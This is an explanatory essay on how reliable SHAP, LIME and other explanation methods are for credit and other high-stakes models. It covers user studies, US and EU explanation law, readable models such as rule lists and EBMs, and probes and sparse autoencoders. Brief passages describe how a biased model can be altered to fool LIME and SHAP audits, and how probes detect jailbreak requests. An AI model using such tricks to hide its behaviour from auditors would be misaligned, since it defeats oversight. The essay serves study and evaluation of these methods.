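A coin toss achieves 50% on both, so the engineer has no guarantee of doing better than a coin. For any behaviour near the applicant and any share, the proof constructs a model that has both by adjusting its behaviour elsewhere.

The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to bend in this way, such as neural networks. It does not apply to linear models, because attribution recovers their behaviour exactly. If a lender constrains a model so that more income never increases predicted risk, the theorem also does not apply to the direction of income's effect, but the constraint already sets that direction, so SHAP is not needed to find it.

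Requiring a guarantee for every possible model may also be too demanding, since explanation methods might work better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether the methods could be used to predict if increasing an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The tabular networks were small, and the experiments did not include the tree-based models common in lending, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the experiments for other kinds of model.

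### How commercial tools did on credit models

The most thorough test in lending comes from FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) built credit-card models from US credit-bureau data and selected 3,000 applicants whose estimated risk of default was above 10%. They asked which four inputs did most to cause each refusal. Five companies supplied answers, and the researchers added four open-source versions of LIME and SHAP.

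Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers tested the explanations indirectly. For each refused applicant, they found another person who was as similar as possible on the four named inputs. If those inputs drove the refusal, the model should usually refuse the similar person too. As a baseline, they ran the same test with four inputs chosen at random. They also counted how many of the four inputs named by one tool were also named by another.

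| | Similar people accepted, complex models | Similar people accepted, simple regression | Inputs in common, complex models | Inputs in common, simple regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, inputs that raised risk most | 4% | 9% | 1.8 of 4 | 2.4 of 4 |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 0.3 of 4 | 1.1 of 4 |
| Random inputs | 33% | 27% | – | – |

On complex models, which had hundreds of inputs, the inputs identified by the best tools, the four SHAP tools in the top row, beat random inputs every time. In another test, changing the identified inputs in the applicant's favour lowered the estimated risk more than changing closely correlated inputs did, so the tools were not just picking out stand-ins for the real causes.

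Two other SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their share, regardless of whether they raised or lowered risk. By my calculation from the reported averages, the model accepted roughly 19% of the similar people these tools pointed to, nearly five times the rate for the better SHAP tools. This is probably because an input that strongly favours an applicant has a large share but cannot explain a refusal. A difference of one line of code can therefore determine whether a tool is good or poor. Two of the three LIME tools ranked inputs the same way, which may have contributed to LIME's poor results, but the model accepted 20% of similar people even for the best LIME tool.

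LIME does poorly here but sometimes beat SHAP in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, which tested something different. They asked what a fairly small change to one input would do. The lending test uses similar people to check whether four inputs together distinguish refused applicants from accepted ones. On the simple regression, changing the inputs that LIME named got 16% of applicants accepted, against 9% for the better SHAP tools. On complex models, the figures were 3% for LIME and 13% for SHAP.

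Even the good tools shared fewer than two of their four inputs on complex models. Blattner and colleagues say most of this disagreement disappears once they allow for correlation and group related inputs, such as different measures of late payment. Their counts support this only partly. Sorting inputs into 14 categories by what they describe raises the overlap from 1.8 to about 2.3. The overlap reaches 3.1 only with four categories, based on the type of loan, and with so few categories many matches would happen by chance.

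The companies also had to find changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year. Their plans averaged 8 changes for the simple regression, and 62 and 137 for the two complex models. With all the changes made, the regression accepted 80% of applicants, but the complex models accepted 36% and 27%. For about a third of applicants, the plan changed none of the inputs cited as reasons for refusal.

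These results come from models less polished than the ones lenders use. The credit bureau also hid the names of some inputs, so nobody could test the last step, turning inputs into sentences for a letter. Still, the results show that a lender can check an explanation tool on its own model before relying on it, without knowing the true reasons for the model's decisions.

### What explanations cost to run

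An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every combination of inputs, and each extra input doubles the number of combinations. Seven inputs give 128 combinations, and twenty give about a million. The model has to run once per combination if the comparison is with a single reference person, and once per combination for each member if it is with a reference group.

Most software samples combinations instead. For their tabular experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 combinations and 100 reference records, or about 50,000 model runs per explanation. At a tenth of a millisecond per run, one explanation would take five seconds, and explaining 10,000 refusals would take one processor about 14 hours. That is fast enough for refusal letters, but a system that screens card payments has to explain its decisions later or use a faster method.

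All of the shortcuts have drawbacks. The fast algorithms for tree-based models don't work on other kinds of model. Grouping inputs into blocks makes an exact answer quick to compute, and the method in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* needs only 64 model runs per reference person for six blocks. But a block for revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit, and the letter has to name a specific problem. FastSHAP, which Popoola and Sheppard describe, trains a neural network to predict the Shapley values, so each explanation takes one quick calculation. The team then has to test and maintain a second model, and retrain it when the first one changes.

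Because of sampling, the same applicant can also get different reasons on different days. Suppose two factors truly contribute 4.0 and 3.8 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3. Their order will be wrong in about a third of runs. Four times as many samples would halve the errors, but the order would still be wrong about one time in six. Fixing the random seed makes the software repeat its answer, which helps in an audit but doesn't make the answer more accurate. Earlier studies had found LIME and SHAP unstable, so Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the results settled. For SHAP on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, that took 3,000 samples per explanation.

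Shares for 500 inputs take about two kilobytes to store, so a million decisions fit in two gigabytes. Reproducing an explanation two years later is harder, because the lender needs the exact model, the applicant's data as the model received them, the reference group, and the explanation software with its settings. The reference group is easy to overlook. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* uses people whose scores fall within a band just above the pass mark, so recalibrating the scores can change who is in the group. If the group is made up of real applicants, the lender may also have to delete their records at some point, and it could then no longer repeat the calculation.

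### When an approximate explanation is enough

Engineers have good reason to use attributions in debugging, even if the attributions are unreliable. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. Suppose SHAP attributes a large share of a prediction to the application's reference number, which should have nothing to do with repayment. An engineer can remove the column, retrain the model and see whether anything changes. This might take an afternoon, and if the clue was right, the team has found a serious mistake that accuracy figures might have missed.

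Shanklin and colleagues are more worried about debugging, because an unfaithful explanation can hide the source of an error or point engineers to the wrong one. Pi (2023), in *Beyond XAI*, likewise suggests that engineers may need faithfulness more than end users do, who may prefer a short explanation. I think an unfaithful explanation can still help with debugging when it makes an engineer suspect an input, because the engineer can test that input directly. But I don't think it can be used to rule an input out, because a small share gives nobody a reason to look further. Bilodeau and colleagues show that an input can have a share of zero and still affect the output. They criticise a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

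A refusal letter has to give the applicant more than a clue about the reason, because the applicant can't run the follow-up test. The lender should at least fix its reference group in advance, check that the reasons stay the same across reruns, and test its explanation tool as Blattner and colleagues did. Advice about what to change requires a different method. To find out whether paying off a debt would help, the lender can change the debt in the application, along with anything that would change with it, and run the model again. Searching more widely takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting whether a fairly smooth model responds to small changes in ten inputs takes about 20,000 runs, still fewer than the 50,000 in their SHAP calculation.

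Attributions are least reliable as evidence that a model is fair. Pi describes researchers who altered a biased model so that LIME and SHAP produced explanations that hid its bias. This works because both methods query the model with artificial records, which a model can learn to recognise and treat differently from real ones. Popoola and Sheppard argue that no method applied after training can certify that a model reasons in the same way about every group, even if nobody has tried to hide bias.

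Attributions helped Blattner and colleagues find inputs linked to gaps between groups. But when they followed companies' advice to drop a few of those inputs, fairness barely improved and the models became much less accurate. Better results came from automated searches that built many alternative models and compared their accuracy and group gaps. These searches didn't require an explanation of the original model.

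## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still be useless to the person reading it. The people around a lending model want to know different things:

| Reader | Question | What would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Has the model learned something wrong? | Attributions for many applicants, and a way to change the data and retrain |
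| Loan officer | Should I follow the model in this case? | What the model takes into account and what it leaves out, and how often it is wrong about similar people |
| Refused applicant | Is this a mistake, and what could I change? | The facts the lender used, and changes that would lead to approval |
| Auditor | Does the system work as the lender says? | Saved versions of the model and its data, to rerun past decisions |
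| Regulator | Does the lender obey the law with everyone? | Letters and decisions for many applicants, and proof that the stated reasons match the model |

Suppose SHAP attributes 10 points of a loan applicant's estimated risk to a recent late payment. An engineer can use that to start testing the model. The loan officer would rather know whether the model took into account that the bank caused the delay, and the applicant would rather know how long a late payment counts.

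Caseworkers may benefit more from knowing what information a tool lacks than from reasons for a particular score. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, hospital stays for child injuries fell by 21% when workers had an algorithm's support. The workers had a good understanding of which information the algorithm used and which only they had. But the experiment compared having the tool with not having it, so it doesn't show how much that understanding contributed.

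### Mostly for engineers

In the early years of explanation tools, organisations used them mainly to check their own models. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations and found that engineers were the most common readers of explanations. Of the eight deployed uses the paper lists, five served engineers, three served staff such as loan officers and content moderators, and none served the people the decisions were about.

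Several problems made it hard to give explanations to users. Explanations often clashed with what experts in the subject believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidental pattern. These clashes helped engineers find faults, but few organisations wanted to show customers such explanations. Some explanations took too long to compute while a user waited, and some risked exposing private data. Many organisations also had no clear idea why they wanted explanations. One research scientist said that senior managers had promoted explainability, and in some places it had become a formality.

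Five years later, demand for explanations had grown more than the practice of providing them. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Four said that explainability was now a legal requirement for their systems, and others had requests from customers. The practitioners used SHAP and LIME to explain models to technical colleagues, but five of the seven who had end users in mind had no standard practice for explaining anything to them. The most common complaint, made by ten of the 14, was that they struggled to communicate with non-technical people.

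Nine interviewees also saw a conflict with security or privacy. One, who described a system for detecting car-insurance fraud, feared that detailed reasons would teach fraudsters how to avoid it. The interviews are too few to measure a trend, but the gap Bhatt and colleagues found had clearly not closed. De Ree's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* describes the work of Tessa Cramwinckel, a Dutch master's student. She found that explainability usually meant that scientists could explain an algorithm to each other.

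### Missing what the explanation shows

Even engineers, who know how models work, can miss problems that show up in an explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave each of 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people had high incomes, a tool that drew charts explaining it, and an exercise with six common problems built in. For example, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the charts showed a spike at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

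On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, though they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw charts with the labels rearranged to make the least important inputs appear the most important. This group had less confidence in the model but were about as likely as the others to consider it ready for release. About two-thirds of all respondents leaned towards releasing it.

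Simpler models don't necessarily make mistakes easier to spot. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula, and the model used either two features or eight.

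People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with its formula hidden. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, pricing it $700,000 above the same apartment with one. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected this overestimate less than people who could not.

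Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula was distracting people from the apartment itself. In their last experiment they added a note pointing out the unusual layout, and the difference almost disappeared. People also corrected mistakes better when they had made their own estimate before seeing the model. Both changes are easy to build, and neither requires a better explanation of the model.

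In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Seeing a standard model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The gain was 4.4 points when the predictions came with a heatmap, which colours the parts of an X-ray that influenced the model.

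The clinicians also saw predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The biased predictions cut clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The difference could be due to chance, and even the top of its confidence interval, 7.2 points, is smaller than the 11.3-point loss.

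The heatmaps did contain a clue, since they highlighted bone density, a sign of age, instead of the lungs. But a heatmap only marks a place on the image, so a clinician had to work out that the model was estimating the patient's age and then decide to ignore its prediction. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. US regulators had been counting on clinicians to catch faulty reasoning this way.

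### When explanations do catch mistakes

Explanations worked much better in a Siemens factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues had 48 workers inspect images of electronic products for defects. All of them saw an AI quality score and a picture of a faultless product, and some also saw a heatmap showing where a defect might be. The workers' balanced accuracy, which averages their accuracy on defective and faultless products, was 88.6% without the heatmap and 96.3% with it. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

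The same paper reports a similar experiment with 113 US radiologists looking for lung lesions. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. Unlike the factory workers, who caught more of the AI's mistakes with heatmaps, the radiologists caught fewer and improved only because they accepted more of its correct answers.

This difference is easy to miss in an overall accuracy figure. Suppose an AI is right about 90% of yes-or-no cases, and a person accepts 80% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The person is right in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76% of cases. If a persuasive explanation raises those acceptance rates to 95% and 90%, the person's accuracy rises to 86.5%. The explanation looks like a success in a trial, but the person now catches only one in ten of the AI's mistakes instead of four in ten. If the model later develops a fault, as models in use do, the person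 will be much less likely to catch the resulting errors.

It is therefore better to report separately how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) provides the data to do this for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In the study, 125 people in five groups saw hard science and mathematics exam questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other four groups also saw either an argument for the answer, arguments for and against it, the model's written reasoning, or a summary of that reasoning. The table compares four of the five groups with the experiments by Senoner and colleagues. Some of the percentages are calculated from other figures in the papers.

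| Readers and explanation | Correct AI answers accepted, without → with explanation | Wrong AI answers accepted, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, heatmap | 94% → 99% | 14% → 3% |
| Radiologists, heatmap | 72% → 82% | 42% → 49% |
| Exam questions, argument for the answer | 61% → 75% | 53% → 58% |
| Exam questions, model's written reasoning | 61% → 76% | 53% → 55% |
| Exam questions, arguments for and against | 61% → 68% | 53% → 47% |

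Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear-cut. People who saw the model's reasoning judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as those who saw both sides. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 53% to 47% with two-sided arguments could easily be chance. Still, that was the largest fall for any explanation in the exam study, while the summary of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only about one point. A product team could test two-sided arguments on its own users at little cost.

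The factory and hospital results probably differ because the explanations were easier to check in the factory. A worker can compare the highlighted spot with the picture of a faultless product and see whether a component is missing. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

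In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, highlighting the path did not reduce the share of wrong answers people accepted on small and medium mazes. It did on large ones, because tracing a highlighted line was far less work than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help on medium mazes either, because they were so hard to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that many earlier experiments found no effect because checking the explanation was about as hard as doing the task.

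Anyone can check an explanation of a maze against its visible walls, but a medical image may not allow such a check. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% when heatmaps were added to the predictions. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

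Averages can also hide large differences between people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with a model's predictions, and to 14.3 when they also saw explanations, which compared parts of the image with earlier scans. The second improvement could be due to chance, and some clinicians did worse with explanations than without. Neither the clinicians' age nor their experience predicted who would benefit.

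Loan decisions are more like the hospital case than the factory case. A loan officer who reads that low income added 10 points of risk can check whether the lender recorded the income correctly, but can't tell whether 10 points is the right amount, because nobody yet knows whether the applicant would repay. An attribution can therefore help staff and applicants catch wrong data, but it is much less useful for catching a model that weighs correct data badly.

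### Three legal duties

US and EU rules already entitle people to explanations, whether or not there is evidence that the explanations work. The rules differ in what an explanation must contain.

Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, US lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit or make some unfavourable changes to existing credit. A ranking of SHAP values comes close to meeting this requirement. For a points table, SHAP uses the same arithmetic as one of the methods in the official commentary, which compares how far an applicant's points for each factor fall below the average. An applicant with 12 points for length of residence, against an average of 30, gets a SHAP value of −18 for that factor.

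For a complex model, the lender would also have to show that its ranking accurately identified the main reasons, leave out factors that helped the applicant, and turn each input into a specific reason. Shanklin and colleagues point out that refusal letters are also meant to prevent discrimination. A plausible but wrong reason could hide that discrimination.

A letter explaining a credit denial may comply with the law and still give the applicant nothing to act on. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) tested the usual explanation methods on consumer-finance data and found that they can highlight features that applicants cannot change, or that would not lead to approval if changed. The paper calls these "reasons without recourse" and proposes scoring each feature by how often changing it would get the applicant accepted, which US law does not require.

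In the EU, the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this requires in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome could be enough, but giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

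A SHAP ranking on its own would probably fail this test. It lists inputs without describing the procedure, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it doesn't reliably predict what happens when an input changes. A result from rerunning the model with altered data, such as "the applicant would have passed with 5,000 less debt", would meet the test better.

Specialists have also doubted whether SHAP charts suit the GDPR's purposes. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts' opinions of the charts ranged from "somewhat useful" to "uninformative", and two thought the charts might mislead people. Some thought a chart could still help a customer contest a decision by showing where to ask further questions. One added that customers could do this "even if they do not understand the explanation". This is a low standard for an explanation, but a chart that meets it could still help someone whose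 income the lender recorded wrongly.

Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. It applies to most kinds of high-risk system, including those for credit scoring and welfare benefits, when the decision significantly affects someone. That person can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A SHAP ranking would cover at most part of this. If a loan officer overrode the model, or refused someone because of a document that wasn't part of the model's input, the ranking would explain the model's output rather than the officer's decision.

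The start date of Article 86 is unclear. The Act's original timetable set it at August 2, 2026. The EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the right may already formally apply. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk seem to be among those postponed, so a lender could contest any request made before December 2, 2027.

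### The evidence is with someone else

Even a lender that wants to explain a refusal may not have the information to do so. Piernot and Ana Jankov argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that EU law is getting clearer about who owes an explanation, but the evidence is still scattered among suppliers.

For example, a credit bureau might calculate a score, a software company's model might combine it with the application, and the lender might set the threshold. If SHAP identifies the bureau's score as the main reason, the lender still can't tell the applicant what lowered it. The Austrian customer was in a similar position, because the phone company had refused her but the scoring company had the method and wanted to protect it as a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much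 the person may see. Even if she saw the full scoring method, she would not learn what score the phone company required.

According to Piernot, companies that connect to an outside AI service often log inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds behind a particular result. If a lender's three suppliers each update their part of the system four times a year on different dates, the lender will have used 13 configurations by the end of the year. When an applicant complains in September about a decision made in March, the system may have changed six times. Running the applicant's data through the current version would explain that version's result rather than the March decision.

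The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to supply documentation and build in logging, but the EU has postponed those duties. If Article 86 already applies, a bank could have to give an applicant an explanation more than a year before its supplier has to provide the means to produce one. Until then, the bank's contract with the supplier has to guarantee at least a version number with every score, notice of every change, and the right to rerun an old version for as long as applicants can still complain.

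## Would a model that people can read solve the problem?

A lender could avoid unreliable explanations by using a model simple enough to read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), arguing that courts, hospitals and lenders should build readable models instead of adding explanations to opaque ones.

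### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, it could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader can't tell which.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while describing the wrong mechanism. ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, with a linear model that included race. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history, so the approximation could depend on race even if COMPAS does not.

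Rudin also worries that people make mistakes when they use complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to weigh separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, but they could see the omission at once in a readable model.

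A lender would not choose a readable model that predicted much worse. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables with meaningful columns, such as income or prior arrests. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' predictive performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. The team improved its predictions much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

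### Rules, points and curves

One of Rudin's examples is a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

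On the Broward County data, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it by minimising:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

When λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best one for these data in under a minute.

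Anyone who reads the list can see that its first rule treats young men differently from young women, and can object to it. But the conflict between fairness metrics still applies to the list.

Rudin shows a scorecard, also built by an algorithm, that adds up points to predict arrest within three years of release. Having at least two prior arrests adds a point, as does being 18 to 24, while being 40 or older subtracts one. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no other points scores 2, a 73% risk. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, a 27% risk.

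Additive models replace the points with curves. The best known is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which is part of the software described in *InterpretML* (2019). With terms for pairs of features, its formula is:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + the sum of fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) over selected pairs

For a loan model, E[y] is the probability of default, p, and g converts it to log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). β₀ is a baseline. Each f is a curve that shows how much one feature contributes at each of its values, and each fᵢⱼ is a heatmap that shows the same for two features together.

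*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the training. The algorithm sorts each feature's values into bins, fits a small decision tree to the first feature alone, and adds a small fraction of the tree's predictions to that feature's curve. It then moves to the next feature and keeps cycling through them all. To make a prediction, the model only looks up each feature's contribution and adds them together.

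With invented curves, an applicant's score might look like this:

| Factor | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | −2.2 |
| Late payments in the past year | 2 | +0.9 |
| Debt ratio | 35% | +0.5 |
| Income | 40,000 | +0.3 |
| Years at address | 12 | −0.2 |
| Late payments and debt ratio together | – | +0.2 |
| Total | – | −0.5 |

The baseline alone gives a risk of 10%, and the total gives 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.5), or 38%. A loan officer can also work out the risk without the late payments. If the late-payment curve is at −0.1 for applicants with none, and the joint term disappears, the total falls to −1.7 and the risk to 15%.

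The model adds up these exact contributions, so the lender doesn't need SHAP to estimate them. As with SHAP, though, the lender still has to choose a comparison group. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains that developers usually shift each curve so that its average across the population is zero. The contributions then compare an applicant with the average person. The lender must also decide whether the joint 0.2 counts towards late payments or debt.

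### How much accuracy does readability cost?

On tabular data, a readable model often performs almost as well as a less readable one. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer gap on 51 datasets. It rates models with Elo, the chess rating system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. After tuning, linear models scored 882, EBMs 1236, and CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, 1475. At those ratings, CatBoost should beat an EBM about 80% of the time.

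But Elo takes no account of the size of a win, and the margins vary a lot:

| Dataset and measure | Linear model | EBM | Best tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default, AUC (higher is better) | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.788 |
| Customer churn, AUC | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.932 |
| Airline satisfaction, AUC | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Aerofoil noise, average error (lower is better) | 4.75 | 1.96 | 1.11 |

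AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the outcome above one without it. Out of 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, the EBM orders 783 correctly and the best model 788. A lender might well accept that loss in exchange for exact reasons for the model's predictions. But when predicting aerofoil noise, the EBM's error is 76% larger than the best model's. This may be because an EBM can't learn patterns that depend on three or more features at once.

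Readable models can perform much worse than opaque ones. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that logistic regression, a standard linear method, scored 0.36 out of 1 on one dataset, while XGBoost, an opaque method, scored 0.97. A decision tree scored 0.93 on the same data, so a team that tried only logistic regression would have missed a readable model that did almost as well as XGBoost.

It is hard to know in advance which readable method to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, which is the lender's task. Methods that search for very small models took much longer to train.

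For images, text and speech, readable models are much further behind. An additive model of photographs would need a curve for every pixel, but the brightness of one pixel reveals almost nothing about whether the picture shows a dog. In a review, the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it, and a fraction of a second of speech means little without the sounds around it. Rudin accepts that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, has brought major gains in computer vision. She thinks developers can still make vision models partly readable, for example by having them compare new cases with old ones.

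### Objections

The most practical objection is that readable models take more work. Someone who knows the subject has to define useful features and decide what "readable" should mean. Rudin concedes that many organisations have nobody trained to do this, but she replies that in high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model.

Suppliers also earn money from secrecy. A company can charge for every COMPAS score, but it would struggle to sell a rule list only a few lines long. Rudin thinks this won't change without a change in policy. She suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists, or at least making suppliers report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The ban would need a definition of "equally accurate", and a regulator and a bank could easily disagree about whether scores of 0.783 and 0.788 count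 as equal. The reporting rule wouldn't need that definition, and it would still force suppliers to try building readable models.

Another objection is that people will game a model they can read. Rudin answers that a well-designed credit score should reward changes that make someone a safer borrower. That answer is good for paying off debts but much weaker for fraud detection.

A model that is readable in principle may be no easier to explain. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between readability and accuracy, but also found that readable models were not inherently more explainable.

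### What readability leaves unsolved

Rudin notes that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, but the credit models that Blattner and colleagues tested had hundreds of inputs. An EBM with 300 features has 300 single-feature curves, and there are 44,850 pairs of features it could also include. At two minutes a curve, a reviewer would need ten hours to read the single-feature curves alone, and would have to start again after retraining. Many features in such models are also engineered, meaning developers calculate them from other data. A curve for "three-month average balance divided by twelve-month average balance" is exact, but most applicants would not know how to act on it.

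Correlated inputs can make even a short model misleading. Suppose a lender has two columns, income and salary, that are identical for almost everyone. One model subtracts 2 points of risk for every thousand of income. Another subtracts 3 for every thousand of income and adds 1 for every thousand of salary. The two models make the same predictions for almost everyone, but someone reading the second would think a higher salary makes people riskier. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) likewise warns that an EBM's curves do not necessarily show a feature's average effect.

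Readers also can't tell from a model whether the labels it was trained on were right. Amsterdam's welfare model was readable, but its labels were still open to dispute.

People reading a model may lack time or training, and even the data scientists in the experiment by Kaur and colleagues missed most of the problems. A lender that switches to an EBM therefore still has to give someone the time to read it and the authority to change it. That person can then edit the model's curves directly, which is impossible with a SHAP chart.

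### Reading the inside of a neural network

When no readable model is good enough, researchers try to interpret the internal activity of opaque ones. As a neural network processes an input, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. In a language model, each layer produces one list for every token, which is a word or part of a word. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains.

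A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. To build one that detects harmful requests, a team labels example prompts as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model, saves the activations from one layer and fits a weight for each position in the list. If a token had only three activations, (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights were (0.8, 0.3, −1), its score would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. The simplest probes average the scores of all the tokens.

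A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It converts the activations, x, into a much longer list, h, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from h. Training minimises:

squared error in rebuilding x + λ × sum of the absolute values in h

The second term pushes the autoencoder to use only a few entries at a time. Researchers hope that each entry, which they call a feature, will then correspond to one recognisable idea, such as legal language. They name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

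In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. The test included jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training) that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data, and one that used about 20 features did noticeably worse on the new jailbreaks. Linear probes also did worse when they had only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

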